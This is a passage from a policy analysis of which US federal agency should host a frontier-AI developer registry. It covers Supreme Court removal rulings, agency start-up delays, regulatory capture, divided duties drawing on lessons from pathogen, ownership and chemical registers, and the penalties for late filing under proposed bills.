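- The Federal Reserve keeps its protection. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court relied on the historical tradition of independent monetary policy, as Jones Day (2026) explains. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) suggests that this may be the only exception of its kind.
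- The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court.
- The Court did not expressly address "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. It had twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of some of them, but Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that *Slaughter* may have put those rulings in doubt.

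An AI regulator is not a court, and it has no history comparable to the Federal Reserve's, so neither of those exceptions would apply. The possible exception for bodies without executive power is more relevant, because a registry mostly gathers information. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case had treated as help for Congress. A registrar that collected filings and reported to Congress might therefore keep its protection.

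But the registrar could not safely do much else. Elsewhere Roberts described investigative and prosecutorial powers as "quintessentially executive", and a court might apply that description to an official who demanded a developer's training logs. Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join the passage about informative powers, so only five justices did. A protected registrar would be safest without the power to compel filings, so another agency would have to make the registry mandatory.

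Congress could try to protect the head of a registry bureau from dismissal by the Commerce Secretary, since that official might count as an inferior officer. But the President could still replace the Secretary, and a court might strike down the protection. Roberts noted that in earlier cases the Court removed the invalid protection and left the rest of the statute in force, so the registry would probably survive such a ruling.

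#### What Congress can still do

Congress can still give a commission several members and require the Senate to confirm them. The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress could set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part before the agency acts, or require more than a simple majority.

Suppose a five-member AI commission needed a quorum of four to raise the threshold for filing. If the President fired the two members from the other party, the remaining three could not raise it to exempt companies until the Senate confirmed a replacement. Congress should limit the quorum rule to decisions that weaken the registry. If the rule also applied to demanding a missing filing, a President could halt enforcement by firing two members.

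Removal protection matters less for accepting registrations than for deciding which company to investigate or whether to publish an embarrassing test result. An official has little discretion over whether to accept a form, and Congress can write the deadline and the public fields into the statute. A President can now pressure whoever decides what to investigate or publish in any of the three kinds of agency.

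Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but warned that presidents can now coordinate the powers of many agencies, so a company that survives one agency's investigation may face a new rule or charge from another. A new AI agency would add to those powers, since it would hold some of the industry's most valuable secrets. The majority answered that protecting agencies from the President never removed politics and often made them more obedient to Congress. That may be right, but a commission whose members kept their jobs after an election was at least harder for one person to redirect.

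### Starting from nothing

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a useful guide to the delay. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis to protect borrowers and other users of financial services. It is formally part of the Federal Reserve System but runs its own affairs under a single director. The last column applies its timetable to a hypothetical AI law signed on 1 March 2027.

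| Step | Date | Time after signing | New AI agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Obama signs the law | 21 July 2010 | – | 1 March 2027 |
| Bureau takes over powers from other regulators | 21 July 2011 | 12 months | March 2028 |
| First director takes office | 4 January 2012 | 17 months | August 2028 |
| First public enforcement action | 18 July 2012 | 24 months | February 2029 |
| Senate confirms the director | 16 July 2013 | 36 months | February 2030 |

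The bureau went without a director after it opened because 44 Republican senators had said they would not confirm anyone until Congress changed its structure. Without a director, it could not supervise payday lenders and other nonbank companies, which was one of the main reasons for creating it. Obama eventually appointed Richard Cordray during what he considered a Senate recess. The Supreme Court later ruled against other appointments he had made the same day, so a future President could not count on doing the same.

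An AI agency might also have to open without a confirmed head, just when it needed to decide who must file. Congress could reduce the risk by letting an acting head exercise all of the agency's powers from the first day.

The bureau had less trouble with money because it drew its funds from the Federal Reserve instead of waiting for Congress to appropriate them each year. It received roughly $160 million in fiscal 2011 and $340 million in fiscal 2012, when its staff grew from about 660 to about 970. The second year's funding was about $350,000 per employee, including the cost of setting up offices and computer systems. Prices have risen by roughly 40% since then, so a similar agency today might need about $500,000 per employee.

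A registry would need far fewer people. With 30 specialists and 20 others to handle personnel, security, legal work and computers, it would cost about $25 million a year. Ten developers sharing the cost would pay $2.5 million each, less than 1% of what a company must spend on AI each year to meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test. Hiring frontier engineers might raise the cost considerably, but the companies could still afford it.

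The delay is harder to fix. The bureau inherited experienced staff and working rules from older regulators, while an AI agency could inherit little more than CAISI. Having fewer companies to supervise should help. The first filings might also arrive no later than under the FRONTIER Act, which gives companies a year before they must register. The delay could hurt enforcement most. If enforcement took two years to begin, as it did at the bureau, developers would by then need far less computing power to build equally capable models.

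The bureau's later history also shows that secure funding and a founding statute do not always protect an agency from a hostile government. Congress cut the ceiling on the bureau's funding by nearly half in 2025, and the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff.

### Is a separate agency worth the wait?

The best argument for a new agency is that its managers would have one job. BIS might take engineers from the registry to clear chip licences, and an Energy Secretary might hesitate to upset a partner in the Genesis Mission. A new agency would have neither problem, and its director could not blame a missed filing on more urgent work.

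A bureau within Commerce with its own budget line and staff would get much of this benefit. The Commerce Secretary could still overrule its head, but after *Slaughter* the President can dismiss the head of a separate agency too. A separate agency would remove a layer of management between the registrar and the President and avoid conflicts with the secretary's other programmes, though how much that matters depends on the secretary.

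Supporters also argue that a new agency could set its own pay, as Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau pay more than the general federal scale. But Congress can make the same exception for an existing body. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have let CAISI pay critical technical experts above that scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Freedom over pay is therefore a good reason to write a better hiring clause for whichever agency gets the registry.

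A new agency would also start without clients inherited from another programme, which is an advantage over the Energy Department. But an agency that deals only with AI companies may become too close to them over time.

Critics object that a handful of developers cannot justify a whole agency. This is fair for a registry alone, since 20 of the 50 employees in the estimate above would be needed just to keep the agency running. But an agency can be useful with very few sites to watch. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency with roughly 100 employees, oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It mainly reviews difficult technical work, though, so an AI agency would have a stronger case for being independent if it tested models or reviewed safety plans as well as keeping a registry.

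Politics is a bigger obstacle. In March 2026 the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Several early supporters of the idea have also changed their positions. In May 2025 Fortune contrasted Altman's earlier testimony with his new call for regulation that "does not slow us down". In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Blumenthal had hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley chose the Energy Department in the bill they introduced two years later.

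Supporters can reply that the politics are changing. IAPP describes a recent shift in Trump's position on overseeing frontier models, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. *Slaughter* might make a President more willing to sign a bill for a new agency, because he could dismiss its leaders. But that power makes the agency less attractive to legislators who wanted it to be independent. Jayapal's plan is still a framework without a bill, and it would break up some of the country's largest companies, so it will probably attract far more opposition than a registration form would.

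Congress could place the registry in an existing agency now and make it independent later. The National Transportation Safety Board began inside the Transportation Department in 1967 and became a separate agency in 1975, after Congress decided that the board could not freely criticise the department that housed it. Congress could move the registry without rebuilding it if the first statute gave it separate staff, accounts and computer systems.

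## Which host is most exposed to capture?

A new agency would have no other programmes to distract it, but it could still come to serve the companies that file with it, which scholars call regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI meets all three, so every candidate is exposed to some degree. The FTC looks the least exposed and the Energy Department the most, because the department builds AI with the companies it would oversee.

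### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself and shapes it for its own benefit. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to keep out new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Stigler also found that in the early 1930s, states tended to set stricter weight limits on trucks where railroads ran shorter routes, which faced the strongest competition from trucks.

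Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Critics think he claimed too much. An essay in the online publication ProMarket, for example, objects to his claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

Under the stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), capture occurs only when an industry's deliberate action repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture too easily. Scholars often cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission that enforced the act to take the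 railroads' view more and more as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

On this test, a bad rule does not prove capture, because officials can write bad rules without industry influence. A friendly meeting or a job offer does not prove it either. Moss and Carpenter add in the book's conclusion that capture is not absolute, so an agency might give in to industry on one kind of decision and resist on others. Nobody can yet apply the test to a federal frontier registry, because none exists, but it is possible to compare the opportunities for influence that each host would give the industry.

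### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts which openings companies already use. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

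| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for their executives and engineers | 7 |
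| Media capture | Influence journalists and their coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that companies would use this influence to get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, which was central to Stigler's argument. Most did not believe that industry had already captured US policy. One example from the interviews, directly relevant to a registry, was that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the compute threshold that defines an advanced model.

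The counts measure what a small, hand-picked group of outsiders considered important, which may differ from what works. They also predate any American agency with permanent powers over frontier developers. Experts disagreed about how much staff moves between government and industry mattered in 2024. But one told Wei and colleagues that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be highly sought after, so the problem could grow once a registry opens.

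More recent research supports the general picture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) studied news articles about large AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a limited source because reporters seldom see the exchanges between a company and an agency's technical staff.

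### Five routes into a registry

A company that wanted to weaken a registry could try five routes:

- **Thresholds.** It could persuade the host to raise the threshold until the company no longer had to file.
- **Trade secrets.** It could label embarrassing information a trade secret. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms" from published reports, which could cover a good deal. The Attorney General and participating states can ask for a review of excessive redactions, but only in the assessments of very large developers.
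- **Expertise.** It could supply the explanations that officials need to understand a filing. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have the advantage.
- **Fees.** It could press a host that depends on its money. This is a small risk if the law sets the fee and every developer has to pay it. The risk is much greater if companies can choose their regulator, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which lived largely on fees from the firms it supervised.
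- **Staff.** It could hire the registry's engineers, or see its own former employees take jobs there. Neither is improper in itself, but an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it.

Companies seeking to influence the registry's host would gain the most from getting the threshold raised, because one decision can remove a company from the registry altogether. The FRONTIER Act as introduced lets the Under Secretary raise thresholds but not lower them, so companies would have to persuade an Under Secretary only once. If a later Under Secretary thought an increase was a mistake, Congress would probably have to pass a law to reverse it.

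Suppose the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^27 operations, two years from now. At the rate of efficiency gains that McKernon and colleagues cite, 10^27 operations would by then achieve what takes 6 to 8 × 10^27 today. A developer could stay just under the new threshold, and so never file, while building a model about as capable as one trained today with 60 to 80 times the present threshold.

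An increase can also be good policy. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold will bring in smaller firms whose models may no longer be near the frontier. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill requires the Under Secretary to take public comments on any increase, publish the reasons, and wait at least 180 days before it takes effect, which gives outsiders some help in telling a justified increase from capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a series of increases would be good evidence of capture if they matched what companies had asked for and went against the advice of the agency's own engineers. Congress could reduce the damage from capture by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it, as the FTC could under H.R. 8094.

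### Two agencies that promoted and regulated

The Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known American example of an agency with conflicting jobs. From 1954 it had to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and regulate the plants' safety. Its regulators relied on the division that developed reactors for much of their safety research, and that division's managers gave priority to a new design, the breeder. At hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, some experts from the commission's own laboratories doubted that its safety rules were strict enough. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to an agency that the Energy Department absorbed in 1977.

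The Minerals Management Service, in the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in the agency's Colorado royalty office had accepted gifts from oil companies. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, another report found that inspectors in a Louisiana office had also taken gifts, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with it. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency broken up that month. By October 2011 he had replaced it with separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

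Many commentators called this capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that the explanation is plausible but warn that it is far from proven. Company gifts and job talks are certainly industry action, but more evidence is needed to prove that they led officials to overlook the risk of a blowout. The agency also had its own reasons to favour drilling, which brought the Treasury billions of dollars a year and which presidents of both parties wanted to expand. Its managers could have neglected safety for those reasons even without the gifts and job talks.

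This uncertainty doesn't matter much for choosing a host, because both agencies had a stake in the growth of the industry they regulated, whether companies pushed them or officials already leaned that way. Splitting an agency removes that stake, but industry can still capture the regulator in other ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has never had the job of promoting nuclear power, yet critics have accused it of being too close to the industry.

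### How exposed is each candidate?

| Candidate | Main opening for industry | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Works with developers, accepts their contributions and uses their models | Can test models on secret questions |
| NIST and CAISI | Needs developers' goodwill for early access | Cannot fine or exempt anyone at present |
| New Commerce office | Sets thresholds and licenses auditors, with few experts of its own | Must publish its reasons for changing a threshold |
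| BIS | Relies on chip makers for information, and has few model specialists | Has its own criminal investigators |
| New agency | Deals with one small industry | Has nothing to promote |
| Security agencies | Buy from the industry, and secrecy could hide favours | Have their own experts on hacking |
| FTC | Would need company engineers to explain filings | Works across the economy and needs little from developers |

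The Energy Department has the same kind of conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission, some of whose work it inherited. Several companies it would test are also partners in the Genesis Mission, the department's largest AI programme. The managers of the department's scientists would already know what the department might lose in a quarrel with a partner, so a company would not need to lobby the scientists.

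The three Commerce candidates have a milder version of this conflict, since one of the department's jobs is to help American business. In July 2025 Trump ordered the department to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI systems. The Secretary could therefore recommend a developer's models to foreign buyers while the new office reviews that developer's incident reports.

Within Commerce, NIST would be the most exposed if it both tested models and decided who must file. Developers could quietly reduce their voluntary help to CAISI after an unwelcome decision. If CAISI's managers then softened a test to avoid further conflict, outsiders would have trouble noticing. BIS depends less on AI developers' goodwill, but it relies on chip makers to police their own exports. That is a bad sign because some large technology companies both design chips and train frontier models.

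A new agency would start without any of these ties, but its staff would deal with the same five to ten companies every day, and those companies would be the obvious employers for anyone who left. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared AI to the young nuclear industry of the 1950s and thought officials were particularly likely to take company jobs, because few credible leaders on AI policy today are independent of the industry. That shortage would affect a specialised agency most. The security agencies also deal with other industries, but if one of them treated a developer leniently, the evidence might be classified.

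The FTC would be hard for AI developers to win over, because they are a small part of its work and its lawyers can build careers by suing them. Its weakness is technical expertise, so developers could mislead it fairly easily. An official who cannot read a training log may have to accept the company's account of it, even if the official is hostile to the company.

### Control by the White House

Political control is a different risk from capture, which moves an agency toward the industry. A President can push an agency in any direction, including against a particular company. The White House reportedly removed Collin Burns from CAISI over his past job at Anthropic. This cut a tie between the centre and the industry, which is the opposite of capture, but it also showed how quickly the White House can replace a host's leader.

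The risk of presidential interference hardly distinguishes the candidates. The President can remove Cabinet secretaries at will and, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, FTC commissioners too. The FTC's low exposure to industry capture would not protect a registry from a President who wanted to spare a favoured developer or punish a critic. Some presidential direction is also legitimate, because voters elect the President but not the registrar.

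The two risks can combine if a company that failed to persuade the registrar asks the President to overrule or dismiss that official. If the threshold then repeatedly rose at the company's request, this would meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, even if the agency's staff had resisted throughout. Rules about staff taking company jobs would not prevent this, because the pressure would bypass the staff.

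### Is a filing duty less worth capturing?

Companies have less to gain from capturing an agency that only receives filings than from capturing one that issues licenses. A licensing agency can keep out new competitors, which is the favour Stigler expected powerful industries to seek. If a developer may go ahead as soon as it files, its rivals gain nothing by influencing the official who receives the form. The cost of filing would not keep many out either, because the fee estimated earlier for the FRONTIER Act's registry, about $100,000 a year, is trivial for a company that must have spent $1 billion on AI to qualify.

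AI companies may not want such barriers anyway. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the technology industry has rarely lobbied for them in recent decades. It also argues that a central AI regulator would probably face pressure from many other groups whose business AI threatens, such as lawyers, schools, health care providers and media companies. These groups too would have less reason to lobby an office that could not block a model.

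But a filing duty is easier to weaken unnoticed. An applicant who is refused a licence will complain and may sue, whereas if an agency accepts a vague filing or never reads one, the company has no reason to object and nobody else knows. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mostly feared weak regulation, so this risk matters more than the lower stakes might suggest. A registry would still give companies less reason to seek influence than a licensing scheme would, provided that officials cannot cancel entries. The FRONTIER Act's registry meets that condition, but other parts of the bill create powers that companies would want to influence, including licensing auditors and issuing emergency orders against models.

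### Which safeguards would help?

Public lists help most against quiet exemptions, because journalists can ask why a well-known developer has disappeared from the list. The FRONTIER Act's list would name only the companies that had filed, so the public would still have to guess which others should have. The host could also publish how many companies each threshold change would exempt and how often it accepts trade secrecy claims. Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. That seems right, because exposing a bad decision does not reverse it.

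Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct and waste inside federal agencies, are better placed to see private dealings. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed that they assess capture, and an article in ProMarket supports the idea partly because courts are poorly suited to the task. At the Minerals Management Service, the inspector general uncovered serious misconduct in 2008, but that did not prevent the failures of 2010. Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order them. They also offer little protection from the White House, since Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

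The Government Accountability Office is less exposed to pressure from the President because it works for Congress. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report every year on whether the organisations that assess the largest developers are independent of the industry. The bill does not require a similar review of the Under Secretary, who licenses those organisations and sets the thresholds. Congress could require one by adding a sentence to the bill. The office's auditors could then compare each threshold decision with the staff's advice and the companies' requests, which is the kind of evidence Carpenter and Moss want.

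Cooling-off rules limit what officials may do after they leave. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but it generally lets them take a job with a company they oversaw. A longer ban that also covers such jobs would make sense for the head of the registry and anyone who decides thresholds. For ordinary engineers it could do more harm than good, because few would join if they had to stay out of their field for years afterward. Recusal suits new recruits better, because an engineer who came from one of ten filing companies can still review the other nine.

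Independent auditors could reduce the host's dependence on what companies tell it, but they also need protection from capture. The FRONTIER Act bars a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the result. Organisations that assess the largest developers would also have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent. Yet each developer would still choose and pay its own assessor, so an organisation with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left over an unfavourable assessment.

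The bill also protects licensed organisations from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, so their main fear would be losing their licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The threat is useful only if the Under Secretary is willing to carry it out. Congress could reduce the conflict at its source by having the agency assign an organisation to each developer and pay the organisation from a fund to which all developers contribute.

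## Can the duties be divided among several agencies?

The FTC looks hard for AI companies to capture but lacks technical expertise, while the Energy Department has the expertise but looks the easiest to capture. Congress could avoid such problems by splitting the five duties among several agencies. The FRONTIER Act would do this to a small degree, since the Commerce Department would hold the filings and the Attorney General would sue. The senators' 2024 framework also included the option of an interagency body.

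The federal government already splits the work on some of its registers among agencies. Experience with them suggests that an outside agency can check filings or punish violations if its task is narrow and clear. But one agency has to be responsible for the list, including noticing who is missing from it.

### Pathogen laboratories: two hosts

Two agencies run the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and anthrax bacteria. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in the Department of Health and Human Services, handles threats to people, and an inspection service in the Agriculture Department handles threats to animals and plants. Anthrax kills both people and cattle, but a laboratory that keeps it has to register with only one of the agencies, and both use the same forms.

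McKernon and colleagues cite the programme as a precedent for an AI registry. A laboratory tells the government which pathogens it holds, who has access to them and how it keeps them secure, and inspectors visit to confirm this. The FBI checks whether each person who would have access belongs to a group barred by federal law, such as felons or fugitives. In 2017 the programme oversaw 276 laboratories, according to the magazine The Scientist.

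The FBI's role is a good example of how to divide the work. The bureau answers one question about each person, so it doesn't need to understand virology, and the host agencies don't need access to criminal records. An AI registry could ask the Energy Department a similarly narrow question, such as whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons contain classified information. The department's scientists could answer it without being told who owns the developer or what data it used.

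The programme has had more trouble passing cases to investigators. The CDC can suspend a laboratory's registration, but when a violation may deserve a fine, it sends the case to its department's inspector general. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) examined incidents in which laboratories wrongly believed they had killed a pathogen. In one case, a Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years.

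The GAO could not determine how many such incidents happened between 2003 and 2015, partly because the programme did not ask laboratories to identify them on its forms. The programme counted 10, and the auditors found another 11. They also found that the programme had referred incidents at various laboratories for investigation, but not two in 2014 at the Health Department's own laboratories. They recommended written criteria for referrals.

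A year later, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) made 11 recommendations after concluding that the programme did not fully meet the requirements of effective oversight. The first requirement it listed was independence. Some agencies were overseeing their own laboratories, which could lead to conflicts of interest. Having two host agencies partly solved this, because Agriculture Department inspectors could lead inspections at the CDC. But the programme had mostly taken such steps after others raised concerns, and had not formally assessed the remaining conflicts.

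The Energy Department would have the same conflict if it held the registry and its laboratories trained a frontier model. Congress could reduce that conflict by having another agency inspect the department's models and decide whether to refer violations.

Dividing the work can also leave no agency overseeing the whole field. An earlier GAO report found that no federal body was responsible for planning and oversight across all high-containment laboratories, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. The number of laboratories had grown since the 1990s as individual agencies pursued their own missions. AI oversight could develop a similar gap if the NSA tracked models' hacking ability and the Energy Department tracked their nuclear knowledge, but nobody kept a full list of models.

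### Company owners: three departments and a shrinking list

The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, was meant to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. It required most small companies to report their real owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. A real owner was anyone who held at least 25% of a company or had substantial control over it. Filing began in January 2024, and the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file in the first year. Police could consult the register, which was closed to the public.

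In March 2025 the Treasury issued a rule exempting every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to file, and the Treasury expected about 12,000 of them to file each year. The rule therefore exempted more than 99.9% of the companies originally covered. H.R. 425 would go further and repeal the Act, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

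Congress had tried to make exemptions difficult by requiring the Attorney General and the Homeland Security Secretary to agree in writing before the Treasury Secretary could create a new one. This did not protect the register, because all three officials served a President who wanted American companies exempted. A rule that the Energy and Homeland Security Secretaries must approve any increase in the AI compute threshold would probably be just as weak.

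The comparison is limited because millions of small businesses had to fill in an unfamiliar form for the ownership register, and many objected. A frontier registry would cover perhaps ten rich companies, so it would attract much less opposition of that kind. Still, a President who disliked the registry could empty it through exemptions without closing the agency that held it. Congress could guard against this by limiting how many registered developers a single rule may exempt, so that exempting more would require a new law.

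### Chemical plants: missing filers and an expired law

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began registering plants whose chemicals terrorists might steal or release. A plant had to report if it held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The department ranked the plants by risk and required the high-risk ones, about 3,200 by 2023, to follow an approved security plan and admit inspectors.

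In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Its owner had told the state health department that it stored about 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, but had not reported this to Homeland Security, which kept the security register. If the two agencies had routinely compared their lists, an official could have written to the owner long before the explosion. The register was designed to stop terrorists, so a filing might not have prevented the fire, but it would have brought the site to Homeland Security's attention.

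In 2014 the GAO reported that nobody knew how many American sites held ammonium nitrate, partly because agencies used different reporting criteria. The AI bills of 2026 would create a similar problem. The FRONTIER Act uses operations, revenue and spending to decide who registers, while the AI Kill Switch Act uses the price of computing and the revenue from one system. If Congress passed both, a company could legally appear on one agency's list and not the other's, and officials would have trouble telling it from a company that was breaking the law.

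The chemical programme also relied heavily on what companies reported. In 2015 the GAO tested a sample of filings from plants that could release toxic gas. It estimated that 44% of about 6,400 of these plants had misreported how far the gas could travel, a figure the department used to rank them. Some of the errors may have been honest, but the department had not been checking. The host of a frontier registry could make the same mistake with training compute if it assumed another agency was verifying the figures.

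The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate. Homeland Security still had its inspectors and list, but it could no longer require plants to report, or inspect them without their consent, or check their staff against the terrorist watchlist. Before the lapse, more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap.

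Choosing a capable host would not have prevented any of this. The lapse also shows a risk of dividing the duties, which is that different parts of the system may expire at different times. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, but if the registry relied on BIS to obtain records, BIS's authority to do so would lapse whenever the Defense Production Act did. Developers would still have to register, but the government would lose its main way of checking whether they had told the truth.

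### What a late registration would cost

Suppose the FRONTIER Act becomes law on 1 March 2027. A developer that already has more than $50 million in revenue reaches $1 billion in AI spending and qualifies as a large frontier developer on 1 May 2028. It has 90 days to register, until 30 July, but files 120 days late, on 27 November. It may have wanted to keep an investor's name out of the government's files until a financing deal closed.

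U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill contains two penalties that might apply:

- The registration clause, section 4(k), sets a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $1.2 million for 120 days. That is 0.12% of the $1 billion in spending that brings a company into the tier.
- Section 4(j) sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating any part of section 4. That would allow $120 million, or 12% of the same spending.

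The bill does not make clear how the two penalties interact. Courts often let a specific provision override a general one, which would favour the smaller penalty. The smaller penalty would also have little purpose if the larger one always applied. But the registration clause is part of section 4 and does not make its own penalty exclusive, so the Attorney General could ask for the larger penalty or both.

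The dispute may be avoidable, because a large developer must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor by the same date that it must register. If this developer had also missed the deadline for its framework, the Attorney General could seek up to $120 million for that violation, to which section 4(j) clearly applies. If a developer published its framework on time but didn't register, a judge would have to resolve the dispute.

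Congress could settle the matter with one sentence, perhaps in Representative Trahan's revision.

Other bills have higher daily penalties, but most of them punish something other than a late registration:

| Bill and penalty | What the company did wrong | Amount for 120 days | Who imposes it or sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) | Worked on or ran a frontier model without registering | $1.2 million | US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in |
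| FRONTIER Act, section 4(j) | Broke any duty in section 4 | Up to $120 million | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Ignored an order to suspend or restrict a model | Up to $1.2 billion | US Attorney General |
| H.R. 8094 | Failed to file information about a model | Up to about $6.4 million | FTC |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Did not comply with the Energy Department's testing programme | At least $120 million | Not specified |
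| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary duties | Lacked the required shutdown controls, or did not report an incident | Up to $240 million | Homeland Security |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency provisions | Defied a shutdown order, for example | Up to $2.4 billion | Homeland Security |

The Energy Department bill has no registration deadline, so it is unclear when a developer that nobody had contacted would start to break the law. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could choose not to disclose a new model without penalty if it had the required controls and no incident to report. H.R. 8094 is the closest comparison because it would penalize a company for not filing.

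The highest penalties are for ignoring orders about dangerous models. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), wilful violations of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also be crimes. It makes sense to punish these violations far more severely than late filing.

A smaller penalty can still work if officials can impose it quickly. Another bill, H.R. 9183, would require large AI data centres to report their environmental effects annually to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains that the EPA would first ask a late operator to correct the problem, and could impose a penalty itself if no report arrived within six months. An operator that was 120 days late would therefore pay nothing. After six months, though, the EPA could act alone, whereas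 the Commerce Department would need another department to sue under the FRONTIER Act.

### Following the late filing from agency to agency

A divided system could give each duty to the agency best equipped for it. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would hold the register, the FTC would demand records, CAISI and the Energy Department would test models, and the Attorney General would sue. This goes further than the FRONTIER Act, which gives neither the FTC nor the Energy Department a role in the registry.

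#### Who notices?

When no disclosure statement arrives on 30 July, the Under Secretary does not know that one was due. The deadline depends on when the developer crossed the revenue and spending limits, and at first only the developer's accountants know that. Even when the developer files in November, the Under Secretary may not realise that the statement is late, because it does not have to include the date on which the company first qualified.

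Other agencies may have useful clues about a developer. If the developer is publicly traded, its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission show its revenue and may show some of its AI spending. The Internal Revenue Service may know what the developer spent on research, but tax law generally bars the service from sharing that information with the Commerce Department for this purpose. BIS would have known about the developer's computing cluster if its 2024 reporting rule had taken effect.

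CAISI might know the most about the model, since the developer may have volunteered it for testing. But H.R. 9363 would bar regulators from using what companies tell CAISI. If Congress passed it along with the FRONTIER Act, a CAISI engineer might know that the developer had trained a frontier model but be unable to help the Under Secretary penalise the developer for not registering.

Suppose instead that the Under Secretary reads about the model in the press on day 20 and writes to the company. On day 40 the company replies that it has not yet spent $1 billion.

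#### Who demands the records?

The Under Secretary has no subpoena power, so the next step is to ask the FTC for help. If the FTC sends an order on day 50 with the same 45-day deadline as its 2024 orders about AI partnerships, the developer's figures arrive on day 95. Someone then has to decide which costs count as AI spending. If that takes three weeks, the government will confirm the violation on about day 116, four days before the developer files.

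This schedule assumes that everyone acts promptly. The FTC might have more urgent cases, or might doubt that checking another agency's filing deadline is a good use of its lawyers. The FTC would also need authority to pass on the records. The FTC Act lets it share confidential material with law enforcement agencies, which clearly include the Justice Department. It is less clear that the Under Secretary's office qualifies, because it would write rules and keep a register but could not bring cases.

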